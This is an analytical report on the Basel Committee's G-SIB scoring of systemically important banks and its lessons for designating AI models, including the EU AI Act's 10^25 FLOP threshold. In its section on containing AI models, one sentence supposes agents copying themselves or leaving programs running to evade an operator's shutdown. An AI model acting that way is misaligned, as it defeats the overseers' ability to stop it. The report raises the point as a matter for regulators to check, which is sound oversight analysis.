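If the indicators are so alike, a regulator might do as well by ranking banks on size alone. Irresberger, Bierth and Weiß (2017) argue in *Size is Everything* that size explains which financial institutions regulators designate.

The ECB data support a milder version. The correlation between the size category and the final score is 0.87, so size alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation in scores between banks, or two thirds with the three Chinese banks included. When Busch and colleagues used the G-SIB score itself as the target for their weighting exercise, total exposures received 67% of the weight, compared with 20% in the official score. They suggest that banks' business models have become more alike, in which case the other indicators would add less information.

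The remaining quarter or third matters most near the borders. It separates Crédit Agricole from HSBC and keeps the custody banks on the list.

The case for making the score depend so much on size is less clear. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that ΔCoVaR is higher for larger institutions, and for those that borrow more or use short-term funding for long-term assets. López-Espinosa and colleagues studied 54 large banks in 18 countries from 2009 to 2011 and found no reliable effect of relative size. They did find an effect of wholesale funding, which gives some support to the American decision to include it in a second score. The findings on size probably differ because the second study covered only large banks. Their sizes vary much less than those in a sample that includes small institutions, which makes an effect of size harder to detect.

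### Equal weights and unequal influence

In *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2019), Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon criticise how the Committee combines the categories but do not address which indicators it should use. They did not need share prices, because the Committee's formula and the banks' figures had become public in 2014. The paper uses figures from 119 banks, and an earlier version, *Transparent Systemic-Risk Scoring* (2016), uses figures from 106 banks in 20 countries.

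Their first criticism is that a category with a 20% weight does not necessarily have 20% of the influence on the ranking. Every category has the same average, because the banks' shares in each add up to 100%, but the spread around that average differs. In one category the banks may all have similar shares, while in another a few banks have almost everything. The second category will influence the ranking more, because the banks differ more in it.

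An invented system of three banks and two equally weighted categories makes this visible.

| Bank | Share of exposures | Share of custody | Simple average | Average after dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 5% | 20.5 | 8.8 |
| B | 33% | 15% | 24.0 | 8.3 |
| C | 31% | 80% | 55.5 | 8.7 |

The simple average ranks C first and A last. This matches the ranking by custody and reverses the ranking by exposures, even though each category counts for half of the average. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 2 percentage points for exposures and 33 for custody, so differences in custody outweigh those in exposures.

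The correction that Benoit and colleagues propose is in the last column. It divides each category by its standard deviation before averaging:

corrected score = average over the five categories of (category score ÷ standard deviation of that category)

A lead of one standard deviation then counts the same in every category. In the example, A and C get nearly the same score because A leads in one category and C in the other. Psychologists and education researchers have long combined test results this way. Anyone building a composite score for AI models from indicators with very different spreads would also have to decide whether to rescale them.

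The Committee capped the substitutability score to address this problem. Benoit and colleagues think the cap is a poor remedy because its level and the choice of category are both arbitrary. In the 2016 data, it moved two banks to different buckets and changed total required capital by more than €17 billion. Other caps they tried changed the total by up to €137 billion, more than half of all the extra capital that G-SIBs had to hold. The bias in the official method lowered some banks' required capital by more than €20 billion, or 16% of their Tier 1 capital (the higher-quality part of a bank's capital), mainly benefiting large American banks and custodians. They add that capping one category gives banks that score highly on another a reason to lobby for a cap there too.

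When the Committee consulted on dropping the cap in 2017, Benoit and colleagues (2017) welcomed the idea in a letter but warned that substitutability would dominate the score unless the Committee also divided by the spread. In that case, large custodians might close other business, such as repo (short-term lending against securities), to keep their capital requirements down. That would leave repo in fewer hands and could make the system more fragile. The Committee kept the cap.

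Benoit and colleagues are right about the statistics, but whether their correction improves the score depends on the reason for the spread. Custody has a wide spread because a few banks hold most of the world's securities, which is also why a custodian is hard to replace. In the example, C holds 80% of custody, and its failure would probably do far more harm than A's, whose lead in exposures is small. After dividing by the standard deviation, the two leads count about the same. Benoit and colleagues partly allow for this, since they accept that a regulator may give a category more weight for economic reasons. Their argument is strongest against a regulator that says it wants equal influence but uses a formula that does not provide it, and the Committee put itself in that position when it complained about substitutability.

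### Exchange rates and other banks

The other criticism in the 2017 letter is that a bank's score can rise or fall when the bank has done nothing, because the score is a share and the Committee converts all amounts into euros.

Suppose an American bank has 3% of total exposures and American banks together have a third. If the dollar gains 10% against the euro, the bank's exposures measured in euros rise by 10%, but the total rises by only 3.3%. The bank's share becomes 3.19%, and its size score rises from 300 to 319 even if it makes no new loans. A bank's share also rises when its competitors shrink. If every other bank cut its exposures by 10%, a bank with 3% that changed nothing would have 3.32%.

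Benoit and colleagues split each year's change in a bank's score into the parts due to the bank's own figures, other banks and exchange rates, and found that exchange rates have a large effect. Between 2014 and 2015, JPMorgan cut its indicators significantly in dollar terms, but the dollar's rise against the euro cancelled the whole benefit. They expected the pound's fall after the Brexit vote to lower British banks' scores, which would let those banks expand their risky business without a higher capital requirement.

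A weaker currency often comes with a weaker economy, so the formula can lower a country's bank scores just as its banks become more likely to get into trouble. Benoit and colleagues propose holding exchange rates constant and updating them periodically, as the Committee does with the bucket boundaries. This simple change would remove a real distortion, though a bank's score might jump in the year of the update. A bank's score would still rise if every other large bank shrank, but that is harder to call an error, because the bank's customers would have fewer places to go.

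*G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), a ten-year review by the Committee's researchers at central banks and the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the sample totals grew by 14.9% on average between the end of 2020 and the end of 2021. Exchange rates accounted for 5.6 percentage points of that growth, and most of the rest came from the revised method. A year later, the currency effect was only about 1.3 points.

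### What banks did in ten years

According to the same review, the average score of G-SIBs fell by 12 points, or 5%, between 2013 and 2022, while the average for the other banks in the sample rose by 1.5 points, or 2.6%. Lower complexity scores accounted for 8.5 points of the G-SIBs' decline. Of the 27 banks that were G-SIBs in 2013 and stayed in the sample, 18 had a lower score at the end. If the Committee wanted the largest banks to become less important relative to the rest, the scores moved in the intended direction.

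G-SIBs did not shrink in absolute terms. When Libertucci and colleagues recalculated the scores with totals and exchange rates fixed at their 2013 values, the average G-SIB score fell at first, levelled off in 2015 and 2016, and then rose above its starting point. But G-SIBs grew more slowly than the world economy and the global financial system, which is better evidence than the official score alone that their importance declined.

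To find out whether designation caused any of this, the review compared G-SIBs with other banks before the method applied (2010 to 2012), in its early years (2013 to 2017) and once the capital requirements were fully in force (2018 to 2022). The comparison covered 126 banks in 22 countries and controlled for lasting differences between banks and for events in each country in each year. Relative to other banks, G-SIBs reduced their derivatives, Level 3 assets and securities as a proportion of their size, and held more cash-like assets. However, their cross-border claims grew in proportion to size. The review found no sign that G-SIBs grew more slowly overall, and from 2018 to 2022 they were larger relative to other banks than before the method began.

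If the weights from ΔCoVaR are roughly right, this result is mixed. Banks cut back on hard-to-value assets, which get zero weight, and expanded cross-border business, which gets the most. Those weights are too unstable to rely on heavily, but the result shows what can happen when a score gives one activity a high weight and another a low one.

Libertucci and colleagues also warn about window dressing, in which banks shrink temporarily before they report. The study uses figures from the banks' year-end reports, so it may understate how large the banks are for the rest of the year. If G-SIBs window-dress more than other banks, part of the fall in their scores may not be real.

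### Market measures against actual failures

Both the ECB study and the work on weights use a market measure as the benchmark, but market measures rank institutions differently. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* found that different measures identify different American financial institutions as systemically important. The measures' rankings mostly matched much simpler ones, based either on how strongly a firm's shares move with the market or on how much it owes. ECB (2015) plotted SRISK against ΔCoVaR and other measures and called the consistency between the rankings "far from perfect".

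So a G-SIB score that agreed well with one market measure would have to disagree with another. The measures disagree partly because some estimate how badly a bank would suffer in a crisis and others estimate how much it would contribute to one. The rest of the disagreement is harder to justify, and it limits how much we can learn about the score from any comparison with share prices.

The longest test of the market measures is Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024), in *Systemic Risk Measures*. Brunnermeier co-invented ΔCoVaR and Acharya co-invented SRISK, so both have an interest in the outcome. The study covers the share prices of 5,417 American financial institutions from 1925 to 2023 and identifies sixteen periods of stress, from the Great Depression to the bank failures of 2023. Institutions with higher values on the measures just before a period of stress generally had lower and more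 volatile share prices during it, and the effect was usually stronger for banks than for other firms. Banks with higher values also lent less. On average, one extra percentage point of ΔCoVaR was associated with quarterly loan growth 1.4 points lower.

They also tested how well each measure predicts that a bank will fail within a year, using data since 1959 on 1,131 listed banking groups and 51 failures. The result for each measure is the probability that a bank about to fail looks worse on that measure than a bank that is not. It ranges from 0.5, which a coin toss would get, to 1.

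| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | 0.571 |
| Expected loss when the market falls sharply | 0.647 |
| ΔCoVaR in reverse (the bank's losses when the financial sector is in distress) | 0.676 |
| Book equity as a share of assets | 0.815 |
| Assets relative to the market value of equity | 0.887 |
| SRISK relative to the market value of equity | 0.911 |

SRISK predicts bank failure very well, but most of its success comes from a simple comparison of a bank's debts with the market value of its shares, which scores 0.887 alone. ΔCoVaR predicts failure only slightly better than chance. It adds some predictive power in bad times, when company bonds yield much more than safe ones, and it slightly improves a model built on accounting figures, from 0.841 to 0.859.

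This does not make ΔCoVaR a bad yardstick for the G-SIB score. A measure of impact need not predict which banks will fail, just as the value of a house does not predict whether it will burn down. But Acharya and colleagues do not show that ΔCoVaR measures impact either. They examined each institution's own share price, failure and lending, and did not test whether the distress of a bank with a high ΔCoVaR does more damage to others. They also did not test the G-SIB score. Failures among banks as large as G-SIBs are so rare that a statistical test of this kind may never be possible, so the argument has to rely more on individual cases.

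### Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank

Two bank failures in March 2023 are the best cases available for testing the score. Credit Suisse was a G-SIB in the lowest bucket, with an extra capital requirement of 1%. On 15 March the Swiss financial regulator and the Swiss National Bank said the bank met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Depositors and clients kept withdrawing money, and on 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS, supported by public guarantees.

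The G-SIB score had identified Credit Suisse as a bank whose failure would matter internationally, and the authorities acted as if that were true. In the ECB's 2018 ranking of 65 banks, it was 50th by ΔCoVaR but 15th by G-SIB score. One case five years later cannot settle which ranking was better, especially because the takeover left the effects of a disorderly failure unknown.

The score does not measure how likely a bank is to fail, so it did not show that Credit Suisse was in more danger than other banks in the same bucket. The extra capital required by designation did not save the bank, because capital absorbs losses but does much less to stop a run by depositors who have lost confidence. The rescue merged Credit Suisse into UBS, another G-SIB. UBS is now in the second bucket, and Switzerland has a single large bank that would be harder to replace or rescue.

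Silicon Valley Bank was far from qualifying as a G-SIB. It had about $210 billion of assets, and most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit of American deposit insurance. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Regulators closed it on 10 March, after depositors tried to withdraw a large part of their money within two days. The law normally requires the deposit insurer to deal with a failed bank at the least cost to its fund, which would have left the larger depositors exposed to losses. On 12 March the authorities invoked an exception for systemic risk and protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed that day.

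Silicon Valley Bank had about 0.2% of the sample's total exposures. The Basel formula converts that to 20 points for size, which would add 4 points to the final score. Even with the same share of every other indicator, the bank would have scored only about 20, against a cut-off of 130. Banks in the sample that are not G-SIBs average close to 60, so a cut-off low enough to include Silicon Valley Bank would have made nearly every large bank in the world a G-SIB.

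The score measures importance to the global financial system, and the Committee has a separate framework for banks that matter mainly in their own country, so it would be unfair to count this as a plain miss. A run on a regional American lender could be a national emergency without being a global one. The case is still a problem for the method, because the danger came from Silicon Valley Bank's similarity to other banks. The score is built from each bank's share of the world's business, and none of its thirteen indicators measures that similarity. The authorities feared that depositors would also run on other banks with large uninsured deposits and losses on bonds. That could happen even if those banks had lent Silicon Valley Bank nothing, and customers could easily have replaced its services.

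## The complexity indicators for banks and possible counterparts for AI

The three indicators in the Basel score's complexity category leave out much of what makes a large bank hard to wind up.

The Basel Committee scores complexity because a more complex bank takes more time and money to resolve, that is, to wind up or restructure in an orderly way. The Committee considers business, structural and operational complexity, but scores them together using three amounts of money: the face value of over-the-counter derivatives, Level 3 assets, and trading and available-for-sale securities. These amounts don't apply to AI models, but the reason for scoring complexity might, since a developer also needs time and money to deal with a model that goes wrong.

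### What the three indicators measure

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Two parties agree an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. When a large dealer fails, someone has to value and then close or transfer every contract, and the other party to a contract may dispute its value. The indicator adds up their notional amounts, which are the sums on which the parties calculate their payments. Suppose a bank agrees to pay 3% a year on €100 million and to receive a variable rate, currently 2.5%, on the same amount. The notional amount is €100 million, but at that rate the bank's net payment is only €500,000 a year.

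Accounting rules sort assets into three levels by the evidence for their value. Level 1 assets have a quoted market price, and accountants can value Level 2 assets from the observable prices of similar assets. For Level 3 assets, such as a stake in a private company, the bank relies largely on its own models and assumptions. Buyers can't check those values quickly, so a failed bank's Level 3 assets will probably sell slowly or at a steep discount.

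Trading and available-for-sale securities are those a bank holds for trading or may sell before they mature. The Committee leaves out the ones that are easiest to sell, such as government bonds. This indicator is less closely related to winding up. A failing bank's hurried sales could hurt other owners of the same securities, but that affects the size of the losses more than the time and cost of winding up the bank.

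### Why these indicators matter more than their weight

Complexity counts for only a fifth of the score, yet it caused the largest changes in 2025 and 2026. It did so in 2024 as well, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2024 list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs)* (2024). The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reports in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) that size has affected scores less in recent years.

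The Spanish bank Santander's overall score rose from 203 to 208 in the 2026 exercise, and its complexity score rose from 150 to 166, according to OKdiario's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026). Each category has a weight of one fifth, so complexity added 3.2 points, or about two thirds of the overall increase.

The complexity indicators probably affect banks' scores so much because banks can change their trading positions faster than their loans, and because the sample totals vary widely. In the Basel Committee's figures, the sample's Level 3 assets fell from €658 billion at the end of 2014 to €464 billion at the end of 2018. They then rose by 63% to €756 billion by the end of 2024, partly because the figures included insurance subsidiaries from 2021. Total exposures grew by 3% in the first four years and by 48% in the next six.

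The ten-year review by Libertucci and colleagues attributed most of the fall in G-SIBs' scores to lower complexity. If the three indicators measure complexity poorly, some of that fall may not have made the banks much easier to wind up.

### Objections to the indicators

Notional amounts don't measure how much work a liquidator would have. One contract for €1 billion counts the same as a thousand contracts for €1 million each, which would take far longer to close. The number of contracts and counterparties would fit the Committee's reason better. Notional amounts can also overstate a bank's exposure. A bank that offsets one swap with an opposite swap doubles its notional amount, although it has almost no exposure to interest rates left. Subtracting one swap from the other would understate the liquidator's work if the swaps are with different companies, because there would still be two contracts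 to close.

Level 3 assets have no market price, so the indicator depends on the judgment of the bank that regulators are scoring. Two banks can report different values for the same asset, and the more cautious bank gets the lower score. A bank that marks a €22 billion portfolio down by 10% lowers its score by about two points, even though the portfolio has probably become harder to sell. This weakness is hard to separate from the indicator's purpose, because these assets are a problem in a winding-up when nobody trusts the bank's valuation.

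The securities indicator is the same for a large portfolio of similar company bonds and a portfolio of thousands of unusual instruments with the same total value. The three indicators measure how much of something a bank has, and none counts its legal entities or business lines. A bank can therefore lower its complexity score by selling Level 3 assets while keeping all its subsidiaries.

### Counting subsidiaries

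The legal structure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers caused much of the trouble when the bank failed in 2008. Carmassi and Herring (2016), in *The Corporate Complexity of Global Systemically Important Banks*, describe the scores of legal proceedings that followed in different countries. Lehman's managers had run the business by product line, with little regard for which company in the group owned what, so when each company entered its own proceedings, the information needed to keep any part of the business running was split up.

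Carmassi and Herring find it surprising that the Basel Committee, and later the Federal Reserve, left out the number of subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve justified the omission by arguing that Level 3 assets and cross-border activity indirectly reflect organisational complexity. To check how much the official indicators capture, Carmassi and Herring counted the majority-owned subsidiaries of the 29 banks that were G-SIBs in November 2013. The count had a correlation of 0.5 with an index of the three Basel complexity indicators, so the index accounts for only about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in the number of subsidiaries between these banks.

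At the end of 2013, BNP Paribas had 2,460 majority-owned subsidiaries, JPMorgan 1,246, Goldman Sachs 356 and ICBC 56. The average across the group rose from 500 in 2002 to 1,078 in 2011, then fell to 1,002 in 2013.

A rough calculation suggests that leaving out the number of subsidiaries could affect some banks' capital requirements. Suppose the Committee added it as a fourth complexity indicator, weighted all four at 5%, and used only these 29 banks as the sample. BNP Paribas had 8.5% of all the subsidiaries, so it would get 42 points from the new indicator, against 21 for JPMorgan and one for ICBC. The figures would be smaller with the Committee's real sample, which is more than twice as large, but a change of a few points can move a bank near the edge of a bucket into another.

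The subsidiary count also has serious faults. It includes shell companies that would cause no trouble in a failure, and it leaves out foreign branches, which a host country might treat as separate companies in a crisis. Setting up a subsidiary costs almost nothing in some places. Carmassi and Herring relied on a commercial database because no official source reported subsidiaries consistently for all G-SIBs. Of Citigroup's 1,945 majority-owned subsidiaries in June 2014, only 31 were known to have assets above $10 billion, although the database had asset figures for just 165 of them. Their count for Citigroup fell from 3,490 at the end of 2011 to 2,325 a year later, but the bank probably did not become a third easier to wind up in that time.

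### Structure and size

A structural measure would add little to total exposures if complex banks were simply big banks. In *Measures of Global Bank Complexity* (2014), Cetorelli and Goldberg examined whether they are, using 170 banking groups, of which 135 were foreign groups with branches in the United States and 35 were American groups with operations abroad. They distinguished organisational complexity (the number of affiliates, their spread across countries and the levels of ownership between them) from business complexity (the range of activities in the group).

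Business complexity was measured with a version of the Herfindahl index, which squares each affiliate type's share of the total and adds the results. A group whose affiliates are all banks gets 1, and a group with affiliates spread evenly over five types gets 0.2. The number of affiliates rose with a group's size, but the other measures were not closely related to size. Complexity also varied by nationality, with Japanese groups having relatively few affiliates, mostly in Japan, and British groups having many, in many countries.

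Carmassi and Herring cast doubt even on the link between size and the number of subsidiaries. The link lost statistical significance once they controlled for changes over time that affected all the banks, such as new regulation or tax rules. Large mergers and acquisitions remained a strong influence. A bank that buys a competitor also acquires the competitor's subsidiaries, but it can make more loans without creating any. As with the studies of size and ΔCoVaR, the results probably differ because one sample contains only very large banks. Both results imply that regulators can't assume that a smaller bank is simpler.

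American banks have only partly simplified their structures since the financial crisis. *Complexity in Large U.S. Banks* (Goldberg and Meehl, 2020) found that the largest groups had fewer legal entities on average, but that the range of industries those entities worked in had shifted more than it had shrunk. The banks remained very complex, so counting entities alone would have overstated how much they had simplified.

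*The Complexity of Bank Holding Companies* goes beyond counting subsidiaries. It treats a banking group as a tree of companies, sorts them by regulatory jurisdiction or type of charter, and measures the tree with companies in the same category counted as one. A thousand subsidiaries under one regulator might be less trouble than fifty under ten, because the ten regulators would have to agree on what to do. The method has been illustrated on only one large American bank, so its value for ranking banks is unknown.

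These structural measures are closer to the Committee's reason than amounts of derivatives or securities, but they are harder to collect and compare. Cetorelli and Goldberg also concede that none of their measures adequately captures the damage a bank's failure would do. Measuring that damage would require knowing which functions inside the bank are critical.

### Containing an AI model

The counterpart of winding up a bank is containing an AI model, which means finding the cause of harmful behaviour, withdrawing the model and repairing it. The Basel Committee and the researchers on bank complexity do not discuss AI, so the analogy and the judgments below on individual candidates are this report's own. Annex XIII, the EU's list of further criteria, mentions parameters, modalities, autonomy and tools as evidence of a model's capabilities or impact, but does not refer to containment.

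The analogy is imperfect because a bank's failure threatens to stop services that people need, while a misbehaving model keeps running until someone stops it. Delay therefore lets the harmful behaviour continue until the developer withdraws the model, and then leaves customers who depend on the model waiting for a repair or replacement.

A developer can withdraw a model quickly if it runs the model on computers it controls, since it can block access or return customers to an older version. If it has published the parameters, anyone may have a copy, and nobody can recall them all. How a company releases a model probably affects containment time more than any feature of the model. Finding the cause of a fault is slow because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that people can read, so developers often have to work backwards from experiments. They must also test whether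 the repair has introduced new faults.

The table gives this report's own assessment of whether each of six candidate indicators can be measured, whether it adds information beyond size (here training compute), and whether it is relevant to containment time.

| Candidate | Measurable? | Adds to size? | Bears on containment time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Yes, exactly, by the developer | Very little | Weakly |
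| Input and output modalities | Yes, as a rough count | Somewhat | Somewhat, mainly during repair |
| Degree of autonomy | Only for a particular product | Yes | Strongly |
| Tools the model can use | Yes, in the developer's own products | Yes | Strongly, if they can change things outside the model |
| Agents working together | Yes, by whoever runs them | Yes | Strongly, if several companies run them |
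| Behaviour explained from the internals | Not reliably | Yes | Strongly, for finding the cause |

### Parameters and modalities

The number of parameters is the easiest candidate to measure and the least useful. Developers often estimate the compute for the main stage of training with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (usually words or parts of words) takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU's cut-off. The compute figure therefore already reflects the number of parameters. Parameter count is also a poor guide to containment, because a developer can block access to a large model as quickly as to a small one. More parameters may make the cause of a fault harder to find and a repair by further training more expensive, but the same is true of more compute. Like notional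 amounts, parameter counts are large and precise but have little to do with the work required after a failure.

Modalities are the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text, images, sound and video. Counting them adds some information beyond the model's size, since a small model may handle several and a large one only text. When a model has a fault, each additional modality gives developers another place to look for the cause and another set of tests to run after a repair. For example, a filter that blocks a dangerous written request may miss the same request inside a picture.

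The closest bank measure to a model's range of modalities is the range of business activities, but the Herfindahl index would suit AI poorly. It gives little weight to an activity with a small share, and a person who wants to misuse a model can choose the modality that hardly anyone uses and the developer has tested least. A plain count of modalities is safer, although regulators would have to decide, for example, whether reading text from a photograph is a separate modality from recognising objects in it.

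### Autonomy, tools and groups of agents

Autonomy is how much a model does without a person's approval. It directly affects containment, because unsupervised actions accumulate before anyone notices a problem. Suppose a model working as an agent takes one action every ten seconds. If a person checks its work every hour, it can take 360 actions between checks, and with daily checks it can take 8,640. Investigators would have to review all of them to establish what happened, and some would need to be undone.

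Autonomy depends on the product as well as the model. The same model may answer questions in a chat window at one company and run unattended overnight at another, so its developer can't report a single figure. A test can measure how long a task the model can complete alone, but this is a measure of capability, which tends to grow with compute. The number of actions between human checks is a better measure for containment, but each business that uses the model would have to report it.

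Tools are the outside programs a model can operate, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. A developer can list the tools it supplies, but customers also connect their own. Counting tools has the same fault as counting subsidiaries, where a shell company counts as much as a major bank. A calculator adds nothing to containment time, but access to payments could add weeks of work to recover money. The developer or customer can withdraw access to a tool in minutes, but this doesn't recall emails or restore deleted files. A useful indicator would therefore count only tools that can change something outside the model, and give more weight to changes that are hard to reverse.

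An operator can easily record how many agents are running at the same time in a group that works together. This number has little to do with training compute, because one trained model can run as a single agent or as thousands. It also changes by the minute. If a regulator used the number from a single reporting date, operators could lower it temporarily, as some banks do to reduce their scores, so the regulator would need an average or a peak over a longer period.

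The number of agents matters less for containment than who can stop them. The method in *The Complexity of Bank Holding Companies* could apply here, with agents grouped by the company that can shut them down and each company counted once. A thousand agents that one operator can switch off together would count as one, while twenty agents spread across five companies would count as five, because all five companies would have to act. This assumes that the operator's switch works and that the agents have not copied themselves or left programs running elsewhere, which a regulator would need to check separately.

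### Explaining behaviour from the internals

Of the six candidates, the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain from its internal calculations relates most directly to finding the cause of a fault. If developers could trace a harmful answer to a particular part of the model, they could diagnose the fault faster and might be able to repair it without retraining. Researchers have explained some individual behaviours this way, but they have no accepted method for measuring what share of a model's behaviour they understand. There is no obvious unit for counting behaviour, and researchers can infer little about the rest from the few behaviours they understand well.

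Like the value of Level 3 assets, such a figure would also rest on the developer's own methods and judgment. A company could raise its share by choosing behaviours that are easy to explain. A timed exercise would be harder to manipulate. One team would plant a fault in a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, would try to find it. The result would depend on the fault and the investigators' skill, so a regulator would have to set the same kinds of fault for every company.

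The exercise could also cover withdrawal, by measuring how many hours pass between the first report of a problem and the last customer losing access. Banking has a precedent for examining such a process directly. Large banks must write plans for winding themselves up, known as living wills, and in August 2014 American regulators rejected those of 11 banks, as Carmassi and Herring note.

Timed exercises are better suited to the duties that follow designation than to designation itself, because they test the developer's preparation along with the model. A model that a well-prepared company can contain may be much harder to contain once someone has stolen it. Similarly, the Basel Committee does not let supervisors consider the quality of a country's arrangements for winding up banks when they adjust a bank's score. But a regulator could reasonably count the publication of a model's parameters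 when it decides which models to designate, because no amount of preparation lets a developer recall them.

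## The European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold

Many of the indicators for designating a model are available only once the model exists, and some depend on how customers use it. The EU's legislators wanted to identify models earlier, so the AI Act's main test relies on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts.

### What the law presumes

Under Article 51, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

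The compute threshold is part of the capabilities test. When the total computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The legislators also mentioned benchmarks and other technical tools but left the Commission to specify them in later legislation. Until it does, compute is the only indicator with a numerical threshold.

A developer can contest the presumption but has to supply the evidence. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), useful evidence includes benchmark results or forecasts showing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, along with details of its design and training data. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier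 case than one whose model used 10^26. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

A developer can't use a model's safeguards to escape designation, because the Commission regards them as part of the risk mitigation that the Act requires for designated models. This settles, at least for enforcement, the case of a leading model with nearly perfect safeguards, which troubled Hacker and colleagues. The Commission's position is reasonable, because safeguards can fail and a developer that escaped designation would no longer have a duty to maintain them.

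The Act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, and the Commission also uses compute to identify general-purpose models. As a rough guide, it looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not meet the second criterion. ESM3, the model of biological sequences, does not meet it either, so it would have to qualify under the exception the Commission allows for unusually general models.

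### Where the figure came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added one. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the law in December 2023.

The legislators did not explain in the Act why they chose 10^25 FLOP over 10^24 or 10^26. In Recital 111 they justified the use of compute in general and called the figure an "initial threshold". They most likely wanted to catch models that matched the most advanced ones, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. According to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the Commission's view is that models of this class used a few times 10^25 FLOP, although the companies have not published exact figures. If so, the threshold was not an estimate of the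 compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

The United States had set a threshold ten times higher in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above that figure at the end of 2024. The American threshold was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, while the EU's covered the leading models already in use. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a factor of ten equals about 20 months of growth. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

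### What counts as training compute

The legislators counted computation from all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and named pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Pre-training is the main training run, which uses a very large body of data. Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has produced.

The Commission's guidelines turn this into a more practical rule. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Under the guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with the exceptions in the right-hand column.

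| Developers count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Tests of the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave |
| Fine-tuning and any other training that changes the parameters | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data they throw away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
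| Training earlier models whose parameters they merge or build on | Training a model that the new one learns to imitate (distillation) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that grades answers during training |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The rule on discarded data can greatly increase the compute a developer has to count. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best trillion, and trains a new model with 70 billion parameters on them. Writing the data takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the new model takes only 4.2 × 10^23. The developer must count both, including the compute used to write the discarded tokens, for a total of about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just below the threshold.

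The table also has a weakness. In this example, if the developer published the 10 trillion tokens, it could leave out the compute used to generate them, and the count would fall by 95% even though the new model would be the same. The Commission made this exception because developers may not be able to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That makes sense for a company that collects text from the internet, but much less for the company that generated the data.

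Heim and Koessler object to counting fine-tuning partly because the scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so a threshold for the combined total has no empirical basis. They also thought fine-tuning would make little difference, since it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was 14%. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. The legislators' broader count now looks like the better choice, although nobody has shown that an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds as much capability as one spent on pre-training.

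### Two ways to estimate it

Developers may choose their own method, and the Commission describes two. The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved

The Commission's example is an unnamed language model that took 370,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. At half the chips' peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

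The architecture method estimates training compute from the model's design and gives the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

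6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Under the Commission's assumptions for H100 chips, a training run of this size would take about 21 million chip-hours, or eight weeks on 16,000 chips.

Both methods can produce wrong estimates. The hardware method relies on the share of peak speed that chips achieve, which is easy to get wrong. A developer that assumed 50% when its chips achieved 35% would overestimate its compute by 43%. The architecture formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so entering their total parameter count would overestimate their compute.

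The formula also shows why a model's size is a poor substitute for its compute. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10^22 FLOP), because the smaller model's developer used eleven times as much training data.

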